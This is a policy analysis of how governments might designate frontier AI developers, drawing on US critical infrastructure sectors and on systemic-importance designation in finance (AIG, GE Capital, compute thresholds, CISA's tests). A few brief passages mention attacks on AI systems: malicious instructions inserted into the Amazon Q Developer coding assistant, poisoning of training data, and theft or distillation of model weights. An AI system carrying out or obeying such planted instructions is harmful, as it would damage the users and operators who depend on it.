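# Designating Frontier AI: Lessons from Critical Infrastructure and Systemically Important Finance

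## What a designation decides

A law for the most powerful artificial intelligence systems has to say whom it covers. Drafters can set a size threshold, describe a dangerous ability, or leave the choice to an official, and each method covers a different group of companies. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on the most advanced AI, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) counted three serious federal proposals in early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, so a company that meets the definition could lose the freedom to release a product when it likes.

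Designation is an official decision or rule that places a sector, company or product in a class with special duties, oversight or support. Governments used it long before AI. The United States treats sixteen sectors as critical infrastructure, meaning systems and assets whose loss would seriously weaken security, the economy, or public health or safety. Financial regulators label some banks, insurers and other firms systemically important, meaning their failure or activities could seriously damage the wider system that depends on them.

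A designation has five parts: the harm that officials fear, the unit they designate (a sector, company, service or model), the trigger for designating it, the consequences, and the route out. The case of GE Capital, General Electric's lending arm, illustrates all five. Officials feared that distress at a lender with $508 billion in assets would spread through the financial system. The unit was a single company. The trigger was a judgement by the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), the US body that can designate nonbank financial companies for Federal Reserve supervision. FSOC designated GE Capital in 2013, which put the firm under rules like those for a bank of the same size. *Understanding SIFIs*, a guide by Liner from the think tank Third Way, recounts that General Electric then broke up the business and FSOC withdrew the designation in June 2016.

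Choosing what to designate is awkward in AI because the feared harm comes from a model, but only a company can obey an order. Drafters usually define the covered models first and then cover the companies that develop them, often adding a test of company size. Small differences in wording then change which companies are covered. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared one federal draft with the California and New York laws. Under the draft, a company counts as a "frontier developer" only if its gross revenue exceeds $50 million, while the state laws apply a revenue test only to "large" frontier developers. A company with an enormous model and almost no revenue would therefore be a frontier developer under the state laws but not under the federal draft.

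### AIG and the idea of systemic importance

Finance took up the idea of systemic importance after the 2008 crisis, and the case that did most to persuade Congress was the insurer American International Group (AIG). Its Financial Products unit had sold credit default swaps, contracts that pay out when a debt isn't repaid, on mortgage securities. As losses mounted, AIG ran short of cash, and on September 16, 2008, the day after Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, the Federal Reserve agreed to lend it up to $85 billion. In *American International Group*, his testimony to Congress as Federal Reserve chairman, Bernanke (2009) listed who stood to lose if AIG collapsed. Banks had more than $50 billion at stake, state and local governments had lent over $10 billion, workers' retirement plans had bought $40 billion of insurance, and money market funds and others held about $20 billion of AIG's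 short-term debt. Bernanke thought even this list understated the danger. Lehman's default on similar debt had left one money market fund unable to repay its investors in full, and investors then pulled money out of other funds too. The government's commitments to AIG eventually reached about $182.3 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Government Assistance for AIG*, though AIG later repaid the Federal Reserve's loans.

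Bernanke told senators that AIG had "exploited a huge gap in the regulatory system," as PropertyCasualty360's *Fed Chief Blasts AIG for Exploiting Reg System* (2009) reported. On paper, the Office of Thrift Supervision, an agency for savings institutions, supervised AIG's holding company. But the risky activities sat in one division, and Swagel (2011) testified to the Senate that no regulator had clear responsibility for them. Supervisors divided their work by a firm's legal type, and none was responsible for assessing how AIG's failure would affect everyone else. Bernanke asked Congress for supervision of all systemically important financial firms. Congress responded in 2010 with the Dodd-Frank Act, which created FSOC.

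The new category was based on the damage a firm's failure would do to others, which is different from the firm's size or the number of firms that fail. Elliott and Litan (2011), in *Identifying and Regulating Systemically Important Financial Institutions*, illustrate this with the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s. Well over half of that industry eventually went out of business, but the economy suffered much less than in 2008 because the failed institutions were smaller and lacked deep connections to the rest of finance. By contrast, State Street and BNY Mellon hold assets for so many other firms that the failure of either would do far more damage than its balance sheet suggests.

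### Four kinds of trigger

The simplest trigger is a fixed threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a threshold as a rule for comparing some quantity with a set value and putting more scrutiny on whoever exceeds it. Dodd-Frank set the threshold for banks at $50 billion in assets. It has since changed, and the California Report gives it as $250 billion. Some laws treat a threshold as a rebuttable presumption, so that a firm or model above it is covered unless the firm proves otherwise.

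A relative score compares firms with one another. The Basel Committee, an international body of central banks and regulators, scores large banks on their size and four other factors, such as how much business they do with other financial firms and how hard their services would be to replace. The highest scorers become global systemically important banks, or G-SIBs. A bank's score depends partly on what other banks do, so the test adjusts as the industry changes, unlike a fixed dollar threshold.

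In a case-by-case determination, an official weighs several factors and makes a decision about one named company or model. FSOC handled GE Capital this way. The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, brings something close to this into AI. It orders agencies to build a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model." The director of the National Security Agency makes the determination, according to the law firm Alston & Bird's summary, *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*. An official who can look at actual capabilities may catch a model that a cruder test would miss, but outsiders cannot check the result because the benchmark is secret. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing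 AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had still not released the voluntary testing framework it finalized in August.

According to Liner, banks complained that the objective criteria applied to them missed important nuances, while nonbanks complained that FSOC's more subjective criteria were too hard to predict. Legislators can combine the two methods, as the European Union has done for AI. The EU's AI Act sets a numerical threshold, and the European Commission can also designate models below it.

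The last kind of trigger is self-identification, where a company determines whether it is covered and comes forward. The July 2026 version of the federal FRONTIER Act, which its sponsor has since revised, would have required large developers to register with the Commerce Department, according to Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). To know whether it had to register, a developer would have had to add up its training runs, revenue and AI spending, including those of its affiliates (companies under common control). Self-identification requires little of the government, but it can fail badly. The California Report cites an earlier AI policy in New York and warns of "null compliance," where companies alone decide whether a rule applies to them, many may conclude that it does not, and nobody else is in a position to say they are wrong.

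A voluntary agreement covers only the companies that sign it. Under a White House accord, six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX) are to hire outside safety auditors by December 31 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). A developer that doesn't sign has no such deadline, however capable its models are.

### Help or restraint

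Critical infrastructure status mainly brings help and coordination. The June 2026 order, which is typical, directs agencies to make it easier for operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, to get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. It also sets up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, in which operators and AI companies can voluntarily cooperate on finding and patching software flaws.

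Systemic status in finance mainly brings restrictions. Designated firms hold more capital against losses, undergo stress tests and write plans for their orderly closure. Elliott and Litan expected regulators to add heavy reporting duties, caps on exposure to any single trading partner and limits on risky activities. Designation also has some benefits. Clearinghouses, which stand between the two sides of financial trades, became eligible for emergency Federal Reserve loans along with their new duties. But in Liner's summary of the industry's view, no financial institution wants the label.

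The two traditions therefore give companies opposite incentives. A utility has little reason to fight a designation that brings it free security tools, but an insurer may go to court to avoid one that raises its capital requirements. A proposal to call frontier AI "critical infrastructure" could mean either kind of treatment.

### Over-inclusion and under-inclusion

Any trigger will leave out some firms or models that pose the harm in question (under-inclusion) and include some that do not (over-inclusion).

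Elliott and Litan examined the consequences of each for finance. When regulators miss a systemically important firm, they underestimate the total risk in the system and have less power over one of its main sources. The firm may also gain a competitive advantage because it escapes costs that its designated rivals bear. It can then take business from safer companies, which moves risk to where supervisors are not looking.

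Designating too many firms wastes money on some that were never a threat, and Elliott and Litan saw other harms. Uniform rules can push different businesses to behave alike, which exposes them all to the same shock. Creditors may read the label as a promise of rescue and stop paying attention to the firm's risks, although Elliott and Litan allowed that markets might already regard such firms as too big to fail without it. Companies near the threshold may restructure to stay below it. Before 2008, several large banks kept risky mortgage securities in separate vehicles that technically complied with the accounting rules. When the vehicles could not renew their short-term funding, the banks took the damaged assets back at a very bad time.

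One badly chosen trigger can produce both errors. The California Report gives company size as an example. A headcount threshold could miss DeepSeek, a small Chinese company with very influential models, and perhaps Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, which are small by some conventional measures. It could also cover huge companies in other industries that are only experimenting with AI.

How much each error matters depends on what the designation does. Designating ten companies too many is a nuisance if they must file a short report, but it gives them a serious grievance if an official can stop their product launches. Elliott and Litan recorded a dispute that follows from this. Some people wanted regulators to settle the rules for designated firms before choosing the firms, while others thought it logical to identify the firms first. For AI, the case for settling the rules first looks stronger, since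 a threshold that suits a reporting duty may be much too low for a licence.

### Frontier models and training compute

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, listed seven in May 2026, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek. The list goes out of date with each round of releases, so legislators have looked for something they can measure, and most have settled on training compute. Developers train a model by running data through it and adjusting its internal numbers, over and over, until its output improves. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. (The similar-looking "FLOPS" often means operations per second, which is the speed of a computer. The laws count the total.)

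The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, while California and New York use 10^26, which is ten times as much. A developer with 10,000 chips, each sustaining 10^15 operations a second, would reach the lower threshold in about twelve days and the higher one in about 116.

Compute has advantages as a trigger. The California Report notes that fairly authoritative methods exist for measuring it and that a developer can estimate it before training starts, while test results come only after the model exists and evidence of its effects only after release. A duty that applies during training needs a trigger that can be assessed by then.

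But a fixed compute threshold quickly becomes outdated. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) estimates that frontier training compute doubles about every six months. At that rate, it grows tenfold, the gap between the European and American thresholds, in about twenty months. Sexton reports that at least 30 models had passed 10^25 FLOP by June 2025, compared with a handful believed to have passed 10^26. Projections for 2030 put 357 models above the lower threshold and 239 above the higher one. The investor David Sacks raised this problem in October 2026, objecting that a draft bill with a 10^25 threshold would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

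Whether those numbers mean the threshold covers too many models depends on the harm lawmakers want to prevent. If they worry about the unknown abilities of the newest systems, a threshold that 239 models have crossed no longer singles those systems out. If they worry about a specific danger, such as help with building a weapon, a model that posed it in 2026 will still pose it in 2030, and the longer list may be correct. Better algorithms create the opposite problem, because they let developers reach the same ability with less compute, and the threshold then misses models it should cover. Training compute also doesn't measure how widely people use a model or how much extra computation a developer can use to run it after training. The California Report concludes that compute should not stand alone and may work best as an easy first filter. *Beyond Training* (2026), which deals with computation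 after training, likewise keeps the threshold only as a pre-screen.

Even a threshold used as a filter depends on accurate numbers. The California Report says that those who run or monitor computing facilities may be able to verify a developer's compute total. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all relied on what companies reported, and that none had set up an independent technical means of verifying it. In practice, the fixed threshold for AI still depends heavily on developers identifying themselves.

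## How a sector becomes critical infrastructure

In the United States, the president decides which sectors count as critical infrastructure and lists them in a directive. A company of any size can belong to a sector. Operators mostly identify themselves as belonging to one, and most of what follows from the designation is voluntary.

### The definition and the sixteen sectors

President Clinton's Presidential Decision Directive 63, issued in 1998, defined critical infrastructure as the physical and computer systems "essential to the minimum operations of the economy and government." It told agencies to work with private owners to remove serious weaknesses within five years. It also asked agencies to avoid new regulation where they could, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026). Later policymakers mostly kept that preference for voluntary partnership.

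After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress wrote the definition of critical infrastructure that still applies (42 U.S.C. 5195c). It covers systems and assets, "whether physical or virtual," so vital to the country that their "incapacity or destruction" would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the national economy, or public health or safety. Congress set no numerical threshold for a debilitating impact. It also defined the harm as the loss of a useful system or asset, so the definition fits a power plant failure much better than an AI model that helps someone build a weapon while working normally.

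President George W. Bush's 2003 directive, known as HSPD-7, told agencies to find and rank the infrastructure that needed protection. The results suggest that the definition alone does little to determine which assets count as critical. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) asked states to nominate assets, and its national database grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006. It included petting zoos and water parks alongside nuclear plants and dams. San Francisco entered its whole light rail system as one asset, while New York City entered its subway stations separately. The department's inspector general found many entries whose importance was unclear, and no assurance that the database included the assets that were critical.

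President Obama's 2013 directive, PPD-21, replaced HSPD-7 and put less weight on lists of assets. It aimed to keep essential services running through any hazard, including storms, equipment failures and attacks. The sixteen sectors it named are still the official ones, and each has a lead agency.

| Lead agency | Sectors |
|---|---|
| Homeland Security | Chemical; commercial facilities; communications; critical manufacturing; dams; emergency services; information technology; nuclear reactors, materials and waste |
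| Homeland Security and the General Services Administration | Government facilities |
| Homeland Security and Transportation | Transportation systems |
| Defense | Defense industrial base |
| Energy | Energy |
| Treasury | Financial services |
| Agriculture | Food and agriculture |
| Health and Human Services | Health care and public health |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Water and wastewater systems |

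President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 22 (NSM-22) on April 30, 2024. It replaced the 2013 directive but kept its sectors. It confirmed the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, as national coordinator. It also ordered a list of "systemically important entities," individual organizations whose disruption could do national damage.

In March 2025 President Trump ordered a review of the memorandum and called for states to take on more of the work. The Congressional Research Service had identified no replacement by March 2026. In August 2026, CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* still put the number of sectors at sixteen.

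### What follows from the label

The lead agency for a sector, officially its "sector risk management agency," works with a council of federal, state and local bodies and a council of companies and trade associations. Many sectors also have an information sharing and analysis center, or ISAC, where members exchange warnings about threats. CISA has offered operators free services such as vulnerability scanning and intrusion monitoring. CyberScoop also lists incident response and real-time threat intelligence, and reports that designation affects how agencies ration their resources.

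The critical infrastructure label does not by itself let an agency impose requirements. Under NSM-22, lead agencies that want mandatory rules must find the power in existing law or ask Congress for more, according to the law firm Freshfields. The Transportation Security Administration, for example, already had the power to regulate pipeline operators but for years preferred voluntary standards. After a ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline in 2021 disrupted gasoline supplies on the East Coast for nearly a week, the agency ordered operators to report cyber incidents and appoint a security coordinator.

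The chemical industry, by contrast, lost its mandatory security programme in July 2023, when Congress let it lapse. CISA had run the programme to keep terrorists from exploiting chemical plants. The House voted 409 to 1 for an extension, but the bill stalled in the Senate. Chemicals remained a critical infrastructure sector, but CISA could only encourage plants to keep up the security measures it had once required.

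Other authorities can also attach consequences to the sector list that its drafters did not plan. In March 2020 CISA published advisory guidelines on which infrastructure workers should stay on the job during the pandemic. Some states gave the guidelines legal force by writing them into their closure rules, and businesses cited them to stay open. An AI company labeled critical infrastructure might use the label in similar ways.

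### CISA's four-part test

For years, the government had no published test for adding a sector. In section 9002 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2021, Congress told the secretary of homeland security to review the list and send recommendations to the president and Congress. CISA's *Section 9002(b) Report* (2021) was the response, and it proposed a way of assessing candidates. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Invisible Backbone*, an August 2026 report from an advocacy group that wants AI on the list, summarizes its four parts:

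- The candidate is a coherent sector, whose assets, systems or networks do a shared job for the economy, the government or the public.
- Disruption of the sector would have a debilitating impact on national security, economic security, or public health or safety.
- Existing regulation, policy and governance do not adequately manage risks across the sector.
- The sector would benefit meaningfully from the coordination that designation offers.

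Only the disruption criterion comes from the 2001 definition. Under the other three, something can be vital to the country and still not deserve its own sector, perhaps because another sector already covers it or a regulator already oversees it adequately. The test guides judgement without scores or weights, and the president still makes the decision.

### Elections, space and the bioeconomy

Homeland Security Secretary Jeh Johnson designated election infrastructure as critical in January 2017, after Russian interference in the 2016 election and before CISA wrote the test for designation. He made it a subsector of government facilities, which avoided the need for a seventeenth sector. States run elections, and many state officials objected to the designation as a step toward federal control. Johnson replied that it was not a federal takeover and that accepting federal help was voluntary.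 In February, the National Association of Secretaries of State passed a resolution against the designation, but Johnson's successor, John Kelly, left the designation in place.

State officials had feared that the label would bring too much federal involvement. Eight years later, in February 2025, DHS was reviewing CISA's election work, and the same association wrote in support of the arrangement. It praised the agency's cybersecurity services, security assessments of polling places and classified briefings, as well as the subsector's council. The Congressional Research Service cites the letter as evidence that at least some partnerships win real commitment. In March 2025, however, the administration cancelled funding for the elections ISAC, which left state officials with less federal help than they wanted.

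Space systems and the bioeconomy (roughly, industries that make things from living organisms or biological processes) were the first candidates under the new test. CISA saw "an opportunity" to designate both, subject to further review, but did not formally recommend doing so. In 2023, Cyberspace Solarium Commission 2.0, a think tank that grew out of a congressional commission, argued for designating space systems. It said that adversaries had already attacked and spied on them and that other sectors depended on them. It also cited their unusual technical features and the fact that much of their American-owned ground equipment was abroad.

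NSM-22 added neither space nor the bioeconomy as a sector, as Nextgov's *Critical infrastructure blueprint gets long-awaited update but maintains status quo* (2024) reported. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, senior officials said that space was already so ingrained in "many different sectors" that a separate one made no sense, and that the bioeconomy's risks "were not unique enough to merit a new sector."

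Officials rejected space because it was spread across the economy and so lacked coherence as a sector. They rejected the bioeconomy because its risks resembled ones that existing sectors already dealt with. In neither case did their reason imply that the technology was unimportant. Advocates are still pressing for a space sector. Members of two successive Congresses introduced bills to create one, and Visner (2026), testifying for the Space ISAC in April, told a House subcommittee that protecting space supply chains could "brook no delay."

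### Does AI pass?

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the president to create an AI sector through a new national security memorandum. It defines the sector as the organizations, facilities, technologies and industries whose primary purpose is to develop, train, deploy and operate AI systems. This would include model developers and their software, the data centers that run AI, the makers of specialized chips, and the platforms that deliver AI to customers. Power lines and fiber cables would count only if they are built specifically for AI computing or become an inherent part of it.

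The definition is clear, but coherence is still probably the weakest part of the case. The information technology sector already includes hardware makers, software developers and service providers, categories that cover most of the proposed AI sector. Matt Hayden, a former assistant secretary of homeland security, told CyberScoop that he expects the government to cover frontier models eventually, though perhaps through the IT or communications sector. The "primary purpose" test would also be hard to apply to a large cloud company, whose data centres may run AI for one customer and payroll for another.

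Officials said they rejected space as a critical infrastructure sector because it was ingrained in many sectors. By that reasoning, AI looks less like a separate sector the more it spreads, and Americans for Responsible Innovation itself argues that AI is embedded nearly everywhere. The group attributes space's rejection to the fact that regulators already covered it, and argues that AI has no comparable regulator.

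CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, raises a different objection in GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*, where he describes AI as something that critical infrastructure produces. "The things that go into AI and make it work are probably critical," he said, giving data centres and communications as examples. He also said that CISA was moving away from labelling whole industries and toward protecting the particular systems whose loss would do the most damage. Creating a sector as broad as AI would conflict with that approach.

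Britain has similarly distinguished AI from its inputs. In September 2024 the government designated data centres as critical national infrastructure, the first addition to that category since space and defence in 2015. It promised operators a dedicated team of officials and priority access to the National Cyber Security Centre. The designation covers the buildings where much of AI runs, regardless of which models run there, so it requires no definition of AI. It also does not single out developers of powerful models.

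The case for AI is stronger on disruption, though the evidence is uneven. Americans for Responsible Innovation points to a 2024 survey in which 64 percent of federal employees said they used AI at least several times a week. But frequent use doesn't establish dependence. If a chatbot goes down, an official can write the memo unaided, and the office is slower that day, but the damage isn't debilitating. Some of the group's other examples, such as fraud detection at banks and analysis of power grid data, are long-standing machine learning systems that have little to do with frontier developers.

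The group is more persuasive about concentration. Many products run on models from a handful of companies, so a flaw in one model can cause failures in many places at once. Software distribution carries a similar risk. In July 2025 an attacker inserted malicious instructions into Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding assistant with 964,000 installations, and only a syntax error stopped them from running. Physical attacks are also possible, as when Iran struck Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026.

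Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, go further and describe AI as becoming essential to managing the grid and protecting communications networks. AI in turn depends on electricity, water and telecommunications. They contrast a failed model at a bank, which might cause an unneeded fraud alert, with a failed AI control system at a utility, which could cut off power or water. They also expect AI to replace human labour gradually, leaving fewer people able to step in when it fails. If they are right, AI will meet the disruption test more clearly as operators lose the ability to work without it. A regulator could check this, for example, by asking how long a utility could run safely with its AI systems switched off.

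As for gaps in governance, Americans for Responsible Innovation names threats that it thinks have no parallel elsewhere. Attackers can corrupt the data used to train a model, steal its weights (the numbers that store what it has learned), or use "distillation," which means querying a model repeatedly and training a copy on the answers. No single agency is responsible for defending the industry against these threats, whereas the Pentagon and the Federal Communications Commission already share jurisdiction over much of the space sector.

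The gap is smaller than it sounds because state laws on frontier AI and the June 2026 executive order already deal with parts of the problem, and an AI developer can share threat information as an IT company. Designation would fill the gap only partly, since it would make one agency responsible for addressing the risk of stolen weights without giving it the power to make a company secure them. Americans for Responsible Innovation recognizes this, and separately asks Congress to direct CISA to audit AI data centres and develop enforceable security standards.

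Coordination helps because a developer can protect its own systems but can't gather foreign intelligence or see attacks on its competitors. A lead agency for AI could pass on warnings, work with other sectors on shared weak points and set common standards. Jessica Maksimov, who helped write the report, told CyberScoop that CISA was the best choice for the role because it already leads eight sectors and works across the whole government.

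But CISA has less to offer than it once did. It has lost about a third of its workforce under Trump and scaled back its help to infrastructure operators, according to *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* (McKay, 2026). It is also missing from the White House's AI task force, and experts told Geller that the task force could stumble in its work with infrastructure operators as a result (*As the White House touts its AI task force*, Geller, 2026).

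Hayden predicted that agencies would fight over which of them would lead, since the Commerce and Treasury departments have become more prominent in AI policy. He had seen the same dispute over space, where every agency had to agree on who was in charge before the paperwork could proceed. Bob Kolasky, a co-author of *Load-Bearing* who used to run CISA's National Risk Management Center, expects companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic to be designated eventually. But he warned against requiring an AI sector to work like the other sixteen, because those are "all over the place."

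The record of those sectors supports him. A 2013 study cited by the Congressional Research Service found that fewer than half of them had strong, active communities working on infrastructure protection. The food and agriculture ISAC closed in 2008 because too few companies used it, and came back under that name only in 2023. Active sectors tended to have strong trade associations and a specific threat that each member company felt. Frontier developers share one such threat, the theft of their models, so an AI sector might work better than most.

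The case for designating AI is fair on disruption and coordination, partial on governance, and weak on coherence. That would support adding frontier developers and AI data centres to the IT sector, perhaps as a subsector like elections. It gives much less support to creating a seventeenth sector ranging from chip factories to chatbots.

### Adding single companies through ANCHOR-CI

DHS has also changed how companies take part, which may make a new sector less necessary. From 2006, companies and officials could hold confidential talks under the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), which exempted their meetings from the usual rules on openness. DHS abolished CIPAC in March 2025, along with several advisory bodies, including the department's Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board. Companies could still talk to the government, but they no longer had the legal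 framework that let them do so privately as a group.

On July 1, 2026, DHS announced a replacement, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure, or ANCHOR-CI. CyberScoop's *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration*, an opinion piece by a former CISA official, describes four kinds of council. Sector councils continue the work of the old ones. Cross-sector councils deal with threats that affect several sectors, and the piece suggests AI as a subject for one. Industry councils cover groups of companies that don't fit neatly into one sector, and regional councils cover local risks.

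Hayden told CyberScoop that ANCHOR-CI lets the CISA director add individual companies to existing sectors. If that meant formal designation, the director could place OpenAI in the IT sector without a presidential directive or a finding under the four-part test. The other accounts describe a narrower power. According to the former CISA official, the director can approve or remove any member of a sector council. Rural Health Information Hub's *Establishment of the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience* (2026), a summary of the official notice, calls ANCHOR-CI an advisory body that gives group advice to the secretary of homeland security.

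The safer reading is that the director can give a company access to officials and private discussions. Nothing in these accounts suggests that this access creates duties for the company or gives CISA any power over its products. Even so, it could provide much of the coordination that supporters of an AI sector want, and CISA could grant or withdraw it quickly.

Companies may still hold back in these meetings. Smart Cities Dive reports that ANCHOR-CI lacks CIPAC's liability protections. Industry representatives said that some sectors had stopped discussing certain sensitive subjects with the government after CIPAC ended. An AI developer that has just found a serious flaw in its own model would also worry about liability. Kolasky thought it was still unclear whether ANCHOR-CI would improve on CIPAC.

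### What a sector label would do about dangerous models

A sector label would be most useful where protecting an AI company also protects the public. The clearest case is the theft of model weights, because a thief who has them can run a model that its developer chose not to release, or run it without the developer's safeguards. Better intelligence about attackers and stronger security at data centres would make such a theft harder. For this purpose, it makes sense for the government to help guard a frontier lab as it does a nuclear plant.

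The label would have much less effect on what a developer chooses to build or release. None of the four tests measures whether a model can find software flaws or help make a biological weapon. Switching off a newly trained model with no customers would disrupt nothing, however dangerous it was, while an older model without dangerous capabilities could cause serious disruption if it failed inside hospital software. Even if both models came under the AI sector, the lead agency would have no new power to test either one before release or to hold it back.

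CISA's newer vocabulary fits the problem a little better. Soon after Congress created it in 2018, the agency drew up a list of 55 "national critical functions," defined by the effects of their "disruption, corruption, or dysfunction." A model that keeps running after someone has poisoned its training data would fit that wording better than it fits "incapacity or destruction." But a model that correctly follows a malicious user's instructions is neither corrupted nor broken. The outages in aviation and banking in November 2026 raise a related difficulty, because they reportedly came from hasty patches for flaws that AI, working as intended, had found.

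Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that CISA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology classify AI systems by how advanced they are, what they are for, where they operate and how they could affect health, safety and security. This would be a separate scheme within the sector. Designing it would involve most of the difficult choices about oversight, including where to set the threshold and what to require of companies that cross it.

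A sector label could even make oversight harder. The group wants the lead agency to secure supplies and speed up construction by coordinating financing, faster permits and use of the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct industrial output. That job would put the agency under pressure to keep AI running and growing. If it also had to halt dangerous models, its two missions would conflict, and much of its contact with the industry would be through voluntary meetings that depend on goodwill.

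Critics see another danger in the close relationship. *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* (Boguslaw, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say that the designation would largely serve to increase surveillance of people who oppose AI companies. This prediction about how officials would use the label is hard to assess because the sources are anonymous. But sharing information about threats is one of the main things that designation provides. Protesters already gather outside AI companies' events, so someone would have to decide whether a protest counts as a threat, and the 2001 definition offers no guidance on that.

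## How single companies and suppliers are picked out within infrastructure

The energy sector includes both the operator of a regional power grid and a firm that services a few wind turbines. An agency with limited staff can't use the sector label alone to decide which to help first. Since 2003, the US government has tried listing important sites, companies exposed to catastrophic cyberattacks, essential functions, and organizations whose failure would spread. Financial regulators in Europe and Britain instead looked for technology suppliers that many banks and insurers rely on. Their approach has come closer to covering AI than the American lists have.

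### Lists of important sites

The National Asset Database started as a short list of sites where an attack could kill many people or do catastrophic economic damage. It grew so large, and came to include petting zoos, because DHS kept nearly everything the states nominated. The 2004 guidelines set some definite thresholds, such as refineries that could process more than 225,000 barrels a day, but the department also encouraged states to submit anything they thought important, so the thresholds excluded very little. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Progress in Developing the National Asset Database* (2006) counted 3,773 malls, only 399 of which met the department's criterion of more than a million square feet.

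Of the 77,069 entries, the database marked 11,018 as nationally significant and 32,631 as not. The other 33,000 or so had not been classified. Indiana had 8,591 entries, about 50 percent more than New York, and New Mexico had 73 percent of all the information technology sites. The inspector general attributed such oddities more to differences in how states reported than to differences in risk. DHS had also kept the states poorly informed. State officials were surprised to learn that the database held a second batch of sites from their own state, and one said that DHS should delete that batch.

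DHS answered that its critics had misunderstood the database. According to the Congressional Research Service, the department called it an inventory from which to draw up lists of critical assets, and had a separate list of about 2,200 assets it considered critical. The dispute mattered because security grants were at stake. In May 2006 the department announced 40 percent cuts to that year's grants for New York and Washington, CBS News reported, and both cities said the department had misjudged their risks. The department maintained that the database did not drive its funding decisions.

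An entry in the database carried no legal duties, so owners had less at stake. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that this would change if a regulator based rules on the database. Errors would be much harder to defend in a list of companies that need a licence than in a planning document.

DHS also runs a narrower programme, in line with a 2007 law, to list the systems and assets whose loss would be catastrophic for a region or the country. The list helps determine preparedness grants to states. *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2022), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that nine of 12 CISA officials and all 10 infrastructure representatives questioned the list's relevance and usefulness. No more than 14 of the 56 states and territories had sent updates in any fiscal year since 2017. The infrastructure representatives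 said that cyberattacks were among the most common threats they faced, and that the list did not reflect them.

A list of places would have a similar problem with AI, because a developer can run copies of one model in many data centres, and losing any one building may not interrupt the service.

### The confidential list under section 9

Section 9 of President Obama's Executive Order 13636, issued in February 2013, required the secretary of homeland security to identify critical infrastructure where a cyber incident "could reasonably result in catastrophic regional or national effects." The Federal Register's *Notice of Completion of Notification of Cyber-Dependent Infrastructure* (2014) describes how DHS applied this. The department asked whether an incident could disable the infrastructure, and then whether that loss could be catastrophic. It treated "catastrophic" as a higher standard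 than "debilitating," the word in the 2001 definition, so most critical infrastructure would presumably not qualify.

DHS sent its first list to the president in July 2013 and confidentially notified the owners on it. Owners it did not notify were not on the list. Any owner could ask DHS to add it to the list or remove it, and DHS promised to explain its decision in writing. A company might well want to be listed, because listed owners could request faster processing of security clearances, which might give them access to classified threat information, and could get priority for technical help. DHS encouraged listed owners to use a federal cybersecurity framework but did not require it. The list outlasted the Obama administration, and DHS's *Support to Critical Infrastructure at Greatest Risk (“Section 9 Report”) Summary* (2018) describes it as an annual exercise.

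Secrecy makes sense because a public list would help attackers choose targets. But it prevents outsiders from checking for the kind of mistakes the inspector general found in the asset database.

The most important part of section 9 for AI bars the secretary from identifying "any commercial information technology products or consumer information technology services" (order text reproduced by the Cyber Policy Portal). DHS can therefore list a bank but not the commercial software it runs on. The exclusion would probably cover both a public chatbot and a model sold to businesses, though it might not cover a data centre that runs them. Even if the whole banking system came to depend on one developer's model, section 9 would be a poor way to reach that developer.

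### From owners to functions

In 2019 CISA tried identifying the services people need first, and then who provides them. One of its 55 national critical functions is "supply water." According to GAO, CISA was breaking each function down into systems, such as public water systems, and then into assets, such as treatment plants. This helps analysts trace a failure from one sector to another, and CISA used the functions to study the effects of Covid-19. The same method could show that several unrelated functions rely on one AI model, which a list of sites or sectors would not reveal.

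Most of the people GAO interviewed had not been involved with the functions, had not heard of them or did not understand their purpose, and they didn't know where their own organizations fit. CISA officials replied that the functions were meant for national risks that cross sectors, and that people with local responsibilities were the least likely to know about them. GAO also found that CISA had no documented plan for what it wanted to achieve. The functions are still useful for analysis, but they don't designate any organization.

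### Systemically important infrastructure

The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had set up to rethink cyber defence, endorsed a more ambitious idea called "systemically important critical infrastructure." Officials would label the targets whose disruption would damage the economy, health or security, and offer their owners rewards for meeting a cybersecurity baseline. PubKGroup's *Carrots and Sticks Proposed for "Systemically Important Critical Infrastructure"* lists protection against lawsuits and priority for federal aid after an attack among the possible rewards. Supporters saw this as a middle way between regulation and purely voluntary standards.

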